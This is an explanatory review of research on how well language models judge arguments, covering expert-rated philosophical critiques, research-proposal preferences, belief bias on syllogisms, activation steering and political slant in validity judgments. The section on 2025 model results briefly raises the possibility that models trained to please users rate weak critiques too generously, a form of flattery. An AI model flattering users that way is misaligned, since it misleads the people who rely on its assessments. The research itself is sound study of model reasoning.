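Another critique concerned the position that only interference by other people can make someone unfree, so a lack of money or ability cannot. The critic compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Both face the same constraint for life, so the critic finds it odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. The raters' overall scores for this critique range from 0.35 to 0.78, depending partly on how compelling they found the comparison.

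The last disagreement was about a proposal to spread ethnic groups evenly across residential districts, relocating households if necessary. The critique says that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores run from 0.13 to 0.70, because raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have considered this objection. Cooper and colleagues think such cases support their view that context helps. If the position had included a list of the objections already considered, the raters would have had less to disagree about.

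Discussion helped the raters separate misreadings and slips from real differences in judgement, which is impossible with IBM-30k's combined scores. But discussion is slow, and these raters were collaborators who knew the rubric well. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might disagree more about intuitions.

### Results for models in 2025

Cooper and colleagues tested whether more capable models are better judges of philosophical arguments. They point out that this might not be so, because companies may train models to please users, which could make the models too generous to weak critiques, and safety training could make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. The researchers gave several dozen models a simple prompt and compared the models' overall ratings with Emery Cooper's on 856 pairs of critiques.

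The table gives the weighted pairwise error rate, which weights each wrongly ordered pair by the difference between the expert's two ratings. Random ratings incur half of the maximum error on average, so a judge that reversed every pair would score about 0.346, twice the random figure. Dividing each model's score by 0.346 gives the approximate share of comparisons it got wrong, weighted by the difference in ratings.

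| Model | Error rate | Approximate weighted share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 | 46% |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | 50% |

Newer and larger models generally did better, as they do on other measures of ability. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, but GPT-5 is clearly ahead of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was the best model in the ArgBench study, which is another sign that tests of older models are a poor guide to how newer ones perform.

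The custom loss ranks the models somewhat differently. GPT-5 is first on both measures, but the much smaller GPT-5 nano comes 11th of 29 models on the custom loss even though its error rate on pairs, 0.152, is close to chance. This is possibly because a model also scores better on the custom loss when its average rating is about as low as the experts'.

The results depend heavily on the judgement of one person, Emery Cooper, so a model with a different but defensible standard would lose points wherever it disagreed with her. She rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. This probably corrected some of her mistakes, but it could also have moved the labels towards those models' ratings, since she had less reason to reconsider a rating when they agreed with her.

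A judge may also be able to guess a critique's quality from its style. Critiques by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. Raters were not shown the source of a critique, but they could often tell when a model had written it. Cooper and colleagues therefore suspect that a judge could score well just by recognising who wrote each critique. GPT-3.5's poor results suggest that models do not automatically benefit from these cues. The risk is greater with a model trained on the ratings, because it could learn the connection between style and score. Comparing critiques by length alone, as Gretz and colleagues did with the arguments in IBM-30k, would show how much of a model's success such cues could explain.

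### Whether extended thinking helped

Many recent models can produce a long stretch of reasoning, usually called "thinking", before they answer. Companies train them to do this mainly on problems with checkable answers. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each consisting of a version with thinking and one without.

Thinking lowered the error rate in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The largest decrease was 0.015, for a small Mistral model, and the largest increase was 0.014, for Claude Sonnet 4. On average across the ten pairs, thinking lowered the error rate by only about 0.001.

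Cooper and colleagues had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess is that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, and that what they learn does not carry over to conceptual questions. Their experiment cannot test this explanation because it did not vary how the models were trained.

The prompt included an instruction to think step by step before giving a rating, so even the versions without thinking wrote out a chain of thought. The comparison therefore shows that trained thinking added little to ordinary written reasoning, not that models judge arguments equally well without any reasoning. It also does not show that training on reasoning is useless here, since GPT-5 and o3-pro, the two best judges, are both reasoning models and had no counterpart without thinking in the comparison.

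### Scores in 2026

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, with 2,140 expert ratings. It is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), and researchers also use it to measure the effects of training. Epoch AI defines the LMCA score as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Higher scores are better, unlike error rates, and the two cannot be compared directly.

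Because the experts' ratings contain noise, the researchers estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85. This is higher than the ceiling of about 0.77 estimated for IBM-30k, even though each IBM score combines ten votes and more than half of the critiques in LMCA have only one rating. Careful raters with a detailed rubric probably explain part of the difference. LMCA may also contain a wider range of quality, which makes high correlations easier to reach.

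LMCA makes up 60% of a broader score that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, published with researchers at Anthropic. The other two parts do not compare models with expert ratings of arguments:

- ACCoRD, which counts for 20%, tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model should not give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.
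- DTBench, which also counts for 20%, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. They concern situations such as dealing with a near copy of oneself. Random guessing gets 40% of them right, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

A score of 0 on the combined index means random guessing, and the estimated ceiling is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, had the highest score in August, 73.6.

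Opus 5's index score of 73.6 combines its LMCA result with two other tests, which can contribute at most 40 points. LMCA must therefore have supplied at least 33.6 of a possible 60 points, so Opus 5's LMCA score is at least 56. It could be considerably higher if the model lost points on the other tests. Cooper and colleagues report that even the best LMCA scores were well below 85. Index scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that LMCA scores would begin to level off near the ceiling in about August 2027.

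LMCA can also test whether models write good critiques. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the existing critiques with their expert ratings. Cooper and colleagues find the second model's ratings fairly accurate, but the index so far covers only how well models judge critiques.

### Choosing between research proposals

Doing well on LMCA does not guarantee good judgement on a related task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Opus 5, which led the conceptual reasoning index that month, performed near chance.

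Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

At first, one researcher's preference matched that of others 53% of the time, hardly more often than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences held with strong confidence after discussion. For preferences held with less confidence, it remained near chance even after discussion. The final test used 92 pairs in which one confident rater had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

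To estimate human performance on these pairs, they used ratings from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that rater. These ratings matched the rater's preference 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals. These researchers had also discussed the proposals with a partner, whereas each model worked alone, so the figures do not show how a researcher would do without discussion.

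Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the best result of 19 models. The others all scored within the range that guessing could produce, which for 92 pairs is about 40% to 60% roughly 19 times in 20. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%, so Fable 5's lead alone is weak evidence of skill. Better evidence is that longer reasoning raised its score from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. No other model improved with longer reasoning in both formats.

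Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% therefore implies that it chose correctly on only about four of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. The human raters and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that this consideration drove 42% of their choices on the 18 pairs, compared with 5% on the rest. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so part of their failure came from applying the wrong standard.

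Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the probability that models gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points. Giving models examples of researchers' preferences helped some but not others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that the models often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

TASTE may be harder than LMCA for several reasons. All the TASTE proposals came from one model, so differences in style reveal less about their quality. A TASTE rater must also predict whether a project is feasible and worth the effort, which may depend more on research experience than on the reasoning in the text. An LMCA rater mostly needs to decide whether an objection works against a given text. A low score on TASTE is therefore only indirect evidence about how well a model judges arguments. The researchers'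 preferences could also be wrong, since they were judging plans rather than the results of completed projects.

The lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a score somewhat below chance may be bad luck. It could also mean that a model consistently prefers proposals that researchers reject, as Fable 5 seems to have done when both proposals answered the same question.

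## Controlled tests with believable and unbelievable conclusions

Crowd and expert ratings mix validity with everything else that makes an argument good. To isolate validity, psychologists use syllogisms and vary whether people would believe the conclusion. Researchers have since given the same kind of test to language models. Many models show belief bias when they answer immediately, most show much less when they reason first, and the best models of 2025 hardly show it.

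### Four kinds of syllogism

The design crosses validity with believability. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
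| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two valid arguments have the same form, and so do the two invalid ones. Someone who judged only the form would accept the top row and reject the bottom row, while someone who judged only the conclusion would accept the left column and reject the right. They would agree about the robins and the mice, which researchers call congruent items because logic and belief give the same answer, and disagree about the whales and the roses, the incongruent items.

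Accuracy alone does not show how a model judges arguments. Suppose a test has 70 valid syllogisms and 30 invalid ones, and half of each group have believable conclusions. The table shows how often three hypothetical judges call each kind of argument valid.

| Judge | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "valid" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
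| Recognises the form, with some mistakes | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Also influenced by belief | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 70% |

The first judge cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, its accuracy would fall to 50%, while the other two judges would still score 70%. Equal numbers do not completely remove the problem, because a judge who accepted every valid argument and 60% of the invalid ones would also score 70%.

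The second and third judges both accept 70% of valid arguments and 30% of invalid ones, so their results differ only when split by believability. A common summary is the belief gap, which is accuracy on congruent items minus accuracy on incongruent ones. The gap is 0 for the second judge and 60 points for the third.

### Acceptance rates for people and models

Evans, Barston and Pollard reported the classic results for people in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983). Participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Both validity and believability affected acceptance, but believability had the larger effect, and participants accepted invalid arguments with believable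 conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues extended the comparison to language models in *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (released in 2022, published in 2024). They used syllogisms and the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. Models reasoned more accurately about believable or realistic situations. According to *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026), the models also tended to call believable inferences valid and inferences that clashed with common sense invalid, regardless of their logical form.

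Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, published accuracy in all four cells for ten models, so the models can be compared directly with people. They built 1,280 syllogisms from trios of terms such as labradors, dogs and canines, and tested the models on 30% of them. The conclusions were plainly true ("Some dogs are canines") or plainly false ("Some dogs are cats"). Each model judged the arguments twice, first answering immediately and then after writing out its reasoning. The table shows acceptance rates for people and four of the models.

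| Judge | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Belief gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1983 | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, immediate answer | 100% | 29% | 19% | 7% | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chain of thought | 96% | 71% | 7% | 2% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100% | 61% | 33% | 2% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 99% | 93% | 13% | 0% | 10 |
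| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 97% | 61% | 9% | 3% | 21 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 99% | 98% | 3% | 0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B, immediate answer | 96% | 90% | 14% | 8% | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, chain of thought | 99% | 87% | 3% | 1% | 6 |

The gaps here give all four cells equal weight, so a fixed tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid" would produce a gap of 0. This largely separates belief bias from that tendency. Chain of thought reduced the gap in all ten models except Qwen3-32B.

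Believability affected the models differently than it affected people. It shifted people's judgments by 61 points on invalid arguments and 33 on valid ones. For nine of the ten models answering immediately, it had a larger effect on valid arguments, and for Qwen3-32B the effect was equal on both. People typically erred by accepting invalid arguments for conclusions they believed, while these models more often rejected valid arguments for false conclusions. This difference may be partly due to the test material, since the models were tested on conclusions as absurd as "Some dogs are cats" and the psychologists used other ones.

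### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

Poddar and colleagues tested a wider range of models, 14 from eight organisations. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three further versions of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. With nonsense words, an argument about calculators, machines and computers became one about blargs, zimons and glorps. Each model judged all 160 syllogisms under four kinds of prompt and three settings for randomness, for a total of 26,880 judgements.

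Average accuracy was 81.7%, ranging from 51.9% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to 99.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, the models scored 10.8 points higher on congruent items than on incongruent ones. The gap was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, at 46.9 points, and was only 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two models did better on the incongruent items.

These gaps are a poor measure of belief bias because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable (80 of the 122 "unbelievable" items) and because the four cells have very different sizes. The published totals imply 18 valid and believable items, 58 valid and unbelievable, 20 invalid and believable, and 64 invalid and unbelievable. A model that always answered "invalid" would be right on 64 of the 82 congruent items and 20 of the 78 incongruent ones, a gap of 52 points regardless of the content.

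Several weak models came close to this. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments and 2% of invalid ones. If believability had not affected those rates, its accuracy would have been about 80% on congruent items and 37% on incongruent ones, a gap of 43 points. The last column of the table gives the result of the same calculation for every model.

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Reported gap (points) | Gap expected without belief bias |
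|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | 46.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 0% | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42% | 39% | 20.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 23% | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 9% | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | 0% | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 95% | 3% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 98% | 0% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
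| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 0% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 89% | 29% | −7.9 | −9.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −13.7 | −24.6 |

On average, the models' general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid" accounts for about 6.9 points of the 10.8-point gap. It accounts for the whole gap of Qwen3-Next Thinking, which rejected more than half of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B probably favoured believable conclusions, although its negative gap suggests the opposite, because it accepted so many arguments of every kind that this tendency alone would have made the gap even more negative.

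The remaining 3.9 points may understate belief bias, because items about invented things like glorps can't detect it. The finding about the best models is more secure, since six models scored above 95% and so made too few mistakes to show much bias of any kind.

Poddar and colleagues found no reliable benefit from asking models to think step by step, which seems to contradict Bertolazzi and colleagues. But every prompt also told the model to answer in exactly one word, so models without built-in reasoning had little chance to write out any steps. Giving models four worked examples lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 79.1%.

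### Obligations, permissions and if-then arguments

Belief bias also occurs outside syllogisms about classes of things. Bertolazzi and colleagues report that Balappanawar, Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) found it across several rules of propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if".

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an argument's content affects how well five models handle deontic inference, which concerns what people must or may do. The arguments had three kinds of content. "It is not obligatory to eat breakfast" agrees with common sense, "It is not obligatory to care for your children" conflicts with it, and "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet" is nonsense. On inferences from a single premise, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 94.0% of the time with common-sense content, 87.3% with nonsense and 72.3% with content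 that conflicted with common sense.

The paper describes Microsoft's Phi-4 as an exception that did better on conflicting content, at 88.0%, than on common-sense content, at 75.9%. These figures seem to be swapped. The other models' percentages fit 200 common-sense problems and 220 conflicting ones, and no whole number of correct answers out of 220 gives 88.0%. If Phi-4's figures are swapped, all five models did better on common-sense content, by 5 to 22 points.

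Some of the apparent mistakes are debatable. Most models did badly at inferring that something is permitted from the premise that it is obligatory. In one case, GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". The researchers used "can choose to" to mean "may", but the phrase suggests that the matter is optional, so the model's answer is reasonable in ordinary English.

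The same study compared two invalid forms of if-then argument. Given the rule that if Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments, affirming the consequent means concluding that she is a first-year because she must submit assignments. Denying the antecedent means concluding that she need not submit them because she is not a first-year. Models mostly rejected affirming the consequent but often accepted denying the antecedent.

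Ozeki and colleagues attribute the difference to negation. The models also had more trouble with a valid form that contains negation, such as "Mia is not required to submit assignments, so she is not a first-year." Another possible reason is that people often say "if" when they mean "if and only if". A child who hears "if you finish your peas, you can have ice cream" will reasonably conclude that they can't have ice cream if they don't finish their peas.

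*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* reports that earlier research on syllogisms found two other errors that lead models to accept invalid arguments. A conversion error is reading "All A are B" as if it also meant "All B are A". This reading would make the argument about roses valid, because everything that needs water would be a flower. In an atmosphere effect, a conclusion seems to follow because it sounds like the premises, as when all three sentences begin with "some". These studies used different sets of arguments, so their results cannot be combined into one ranking of invalid forms.

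### A competition on content and form

In early 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language technology, asked teams to build systems that judge syllogisms by form alone. The competition covered English and eleven other languages. One training example is an invalid argument with a true conclusion. Its premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and its conclusion is that every canine is a mammal.

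The organisers ranked systems by accuracy and by a "content effect", which averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones. The second gap is unrelated to belief, so a system can have a high content effect just because it labels too many arguments invalid.

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) illustrates the problem. In its system, a language model translated each syllogism into formulas, and a logic solver decided whether the conclusion followed. Used alone, this method had a content effect of 26.3, even though whether a conclusion was believable made almost no difference to its accuracy. It accepted 50.5% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9% of those with unbelievable ones, and rejected 98.0% and 97.2% of the corresponding invalid arguments. It erred much more often on valid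 arguments because a translation mistake usually breaks a proof but rarely makes an invalid argument provable.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had more success with a similar method. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters judged 84.2% of 500 syllogisms correctly on its own, with a content effect of 14.7. When the model only translated the sentences, one at a time, and a theorem prover judged the argument, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the content effect fell to 2.3. The prover was essential to this improvement, since accuracy fell to 79.2% and the content effect rose to 20.2 when the model judged the translated formulas itself. Translating the whole syllogism at once worked about equally well as translating it sentence by sentence.

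Even a system with no bias gets a content effect above zero, because the measure ignores the direction of each difference and so chance differences cannot cancel out. Kartáč and colleagues show that if an unbiased system has accuracy a and each of the four groups contains N syllogisms, its expected content effect is about

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

The English test had about 48 syllogisms per group, so a system that was right 98% of the time would be expected to score about 2.3. Only four of the English submissions had content effects that differed significantly from an unbiased system's. The others may still have had some bias, since a test of 191 syllogisms can easily miss a small bias.

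Wrong labels are also a problem at this level of accuracy. Kartáč and colleagues trace ten of their system's 21 errors on the 500 practice syllogisms to mistakes in the answer key. For example, the key marked as invalid an argument that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, so no birds can fly. The premise that all animals are flightless is absurd, but the conclusion follows. This seems to be the kind of mistake that belief bias would predict.

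None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer than five mistakes per thousand judgements in 2025, so testing its successors on two-premise syllogisms would probably reveal little. Some models still show a related weakness on harder tasks. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise their beliefs properly when they receive conflicting evidence, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. But keeping an earlier belief despite conflicting evidence is a different mistake from misjudging validity, and extended thinking suppressed it in at least one model, Qwen3-32B.

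### Do models answer a different question?

Calling the whale argument bad is sensible in everyday life. Anyone who knows that whales don't walk also knows that a premise must be false, and has no reason to be persuaded. A model that rejects the argument may therefore be judging whether to believe the conclusion, which is what people usually care about. The answer words can encourage this reading. Poddar and colleagues had models answer "correct" or "incorrect", and "correct" could easily mean "true".

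But Bertolazzi and colleagues told models to answer "valid" if the conclusion logically follows from the premises. When it answered immediately, Qwen2.5-32B still rejected 39% of valid arguments with false conclusions and none of those with true conclusions. When it could reason first, with the same definition, it rejected only 7% of the valid arguments with false conclusions. It could evidently interpret the question correctly, so its immediate answers look more like mistakes than answers to a different question.

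Nonsense words provide a second check, because no one can judge a conclusion such as "all glorps are zimons" by whether it is true. A model that understands logic but tends to judge truth instead of validity should do well on these items. On the deontic syllogisms of Ozeki and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 73.1% of nonsense items correctly, compared with 83.1% of common-sense items and 78.8% of items that conflicted with common sense. Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.3% on nonsense items, below the 50% expected from guessing. These models had trouble with the logical form itself, although the unfamiliar words may also have made the arguments harder to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not have this trouble. In a test by Poddar and colleagues, it gave the same verdict on the ordinary and nonsense versions of an argument 99.2% of the time.

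The objection also assumes that models lean towards everyday judgement. Newer reasoning models tend to lean the other way. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, collected 200 short inferences, including many on which textbook logic and ordinary judgement disagree:

| Inference | Textbook logic | Everyday judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | Valid | Unacceptable |
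| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Valid | Unacceptable |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Invalid | Acceptable |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Invalid | Acceptable |

The prompt asked only whether the conclusion follows. On inferences like the one about the blue car, the four reasoning models almost always gave the textbook answer. One of them worked through the definition of "if" in classical logic and concluded that the inference was valid. Versions of the same models without reasoning training often gave answers closer to everyday judgement when they wrote out their reasoning.

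The researchers then told the models which standard to use. Where the two standards conflict, a model scores 1 if it always follows formal logic and −1 if it always follows everyday judgement. When told to use everyday judgement, no model scored below about −0.65, and OpenAI's two open-weight models stayed near 0. Instructions to use formal logic worked much better. Instructions therefore help, but don't fully determine which standard a model uses. The study's standard for everyday judgement comes from the literature and from annotators trained in logic, who may not represent everyone.

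### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of belief bias in the models' internal representations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a list of numbers, called activations. The list can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The researchers found a direction for validity by having a model judge the syllogisms and recording its activations just before each answer. They then subtracted the average activation for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. They found a direction for plausibility the same way, using single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", that the model judged true or false. They sorted the items by the model's own answers, even when those were wrong, because they wanted to know what the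 model treats as valid or true.

They then checked whether these directions affect the models' answers. They added the validity direction to a model's activations when it was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when it was about to answer "valid", a technique called steering. Steering reversed nearly every answer when applied in the late layers and almost none in the early layers. Steering statements along the plausibility direction worked equally well.

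The validity and plausibility directions overlap. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the layers where steering worked, the similarity was about 0.5 to 0.6 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. For comparison, the researchers also extracted directions for two unrelated judgements, whether a request is harmless and whether one word names a broader category than another. The validity direction's similarity to these was between −0.17 and 0.13.

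Because of the overlap, pushing a model towards "true" also pushes it towards "valid". Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some late layers reversed most of a model's verdicts on whether syllogisms were valid, and doing the same with the validity direction reversed most of its judgements of truth. This worked in nine of the ten models. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half of the answers.

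Models with more overlap also had more belief bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity was associated with a belief gap that was about 5.6 points larger, controlling for whether the model used chain of thought.

Finally, the researchers tried to remove the bias. They subtracted a model's average activations when judging truth from its average activations when judging validity, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. For Qwen2.5-32B, the belief gap fell from 35 points to 7, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made nearly as many mistakes, but they no longer depended much on whether the conclusion was believable. For Qwen3-14B, the gap fell from 21 points to 4. The researchers chose the layer and multiplier because they gave good results, so the method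 might do less well on new arguments.

Steering a model along the plausibility direction can change its judgment of validity, but this does not show that the same process normally occurs when a model misjudges an argument. The main reason for doubt is that chain of thought greatly reduced belief bias without significantly changing the overlap between the plausibility and validity directions. Overlap may make a model vulnerable to the bias, while written reasoning gives it another way to reach the answer.

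The overlap might also partly reflect the choice of answer words rather than a confusion of two concepts. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and the researchers measured activations just before the model produced one of them. The comparison with "harmless", another favourable word, makes this explanation less likely. A stronger check would give the models neutral answer words, such as "A" and "B", and swap their meanings between trials.

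Research on circuits, the groups of components a model uses for particular tasks, supports the idea that models mix logic with belief. Akinfaderin and Diallo describe a circuit for syllogisms that Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) identified. It suppresses the term that the premises share ("mammals" in the whale argument) and passes information about the other terms to the conclusion. Other components that encode world knowledge interfere with it. On this account, a model has a procedure that works for any content, but its beliefs can distort the result.

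Valentino and colleagues (2026) also used steering, but derived their direction from the contrast between a model's correct answers and its belief-biased ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues call this effective but point out that it does not explain where the bias comes from. They guess, without testing it, that models learn the bias from their training texts, where most valid arguments also have true premises and therefore true conclusions. Valid arguments for false conclusions would rarely appear, so training would do little to teach a model to separate validity from truth.

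*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support from small networks trained from scratch on controlled data. The networks had to work out an order from a chain of comparisons, as when Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen. One particular order appeared very often in training. When later premises reversed this order, the networks' immediate answers mostly followed the familiar order and contradicted the premises. With enough intermediate reasoning steps, the networks followed the premises instead, and they needed more steps when the two items being compared were further apart in the chain.

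## Tests that change presentation and keep the logic

Validity depends on an argument's form, so two arguments with the same form should get the same verdict. If a model accepts one and rejects the other, it has made a mistake that researchers can detect without anyone rating either argument. They can therefore test a model by changing details that don't affect validity, such as the names in an argument or the order of its premises, and checking whether the verdict changes.

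Tests that change an argument's presentation but keep its logic miss some mistakes. A model that labels every argument valid passes them because its verdict never changes, so researchers also need invalid versions to catch it.

### Political arguments with the same form

Gubelmann and Karray (2025), in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs’ Judgements*, used this idea to look for political bias. They wrote arguments comparing a Republican and a Democrat, then made a second version of each with the parties and politicians swapped. They also made each argument invalid by changing one word.

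| | Leaning right | Leaning left |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Any Republican politician is superior to any Democratic one. Haley is a Republican and Harris a Democrat. So Haley is superior to Harris. | Any Democratic politician is superior to any Republican one. Haley is a Republican and Harris a Democrat. So Harris is superior to Haley. |
| Invalid | Any Republican politician is comparable to any Democratic one. Haley is a Republican and Harris a Democrat. So Haley is superior to Harris. | Any Democratic politician is comparable to any Republican one. Haley is a Republican and Harris a Democrat. So Harris is superior to Haley. |

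Half of the arguments were inductive: the speaker thinks one party is more competent on the issues that matter most to her, and concludes that she prefers its politician. Changing "more competent" to "less competent" turned a good argument into a bad one. The left- and right-leaning versions do not match exactly, because right-leaning speakers cared about issues such as immigration and left-leaning speakers about issues such as abortion and healthcare.

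Each argument came in four versions: the original, one with the conclusion at the end, one with the premises reordered, and one with the irrelevant sentence "the sun rises every day" added. The researchers also varied the instructions and gave the models 0, 8 or 32 worked examples. This produced 3,216 English prompts, and they wrote the same number in German about Swiss politics. They tested ten models, most of them at two levels of numerical precision, for a total of 16 configurations.

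Average accuracy in English was 68% without examples and 77% with 32. The table shows how eight of the models did on the English arguments. "Good" arguments are those that are either valid or inductively strong.

| Model | Good arguments rejected (32 examples) | Bad arguments accepted (32 examples) | Slant, no examples (points) | Slant, 32 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 3% | −2 | 0 |
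| Llama 3 70B | 10% | 16% | −4 | −4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9% | 19% | −4 | −4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 4% | −2 | −6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 8% | −5 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13% | 46% | −4 | −4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 58% | −9 | −7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 72% | −10 | −9 |

To measure a model's slant, Gubelmann and Karray take the number of bad arguments it wrongly accepts from each political side and subtract the number of good ones it wrongly rejects. They then subtract the left's result from the right's and divide by the number of arguments per side. Because both sides have equally many good arguments, this equals the share of right-leaning arguments the model accepts minus the share of left-leaning ones. A slant of −6 means the model accepted left-leaning arguments 6 percentage points more often.

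The average slant in English was −6 without examples and −4 with 32 examples. In German, the average went from −3 to +1. Eleven of the 16 configurations had a statistically significant slant to the left in English, though the test treated three runs of the same prompts as independent, which exaggerates significance. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, had almost no slant. The researchers had expected more bias on the inductive arguments, where there is more room for opinion, but found slightly less (−3, compared with −5 on the deductive ones).

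These averages can hide inconsistency. A model that wrongly favours the left in ten pairs and the right in ten others has a slant of 0, even though its verdicts differ within all twenty pairs. The share of pairs with different verdicts would show this, but the paper doesn't report it.

The irrelevant sentence, which said that the sun rises every day, hurt performance far more than political content did. Models recognised only about 20% of good arguments containing it when given no examples, and about 60% when given 32. Adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid. If the conclusion is true in every situation where the original premises are true, it is also true in the subset of those situations where the sun rises every day.

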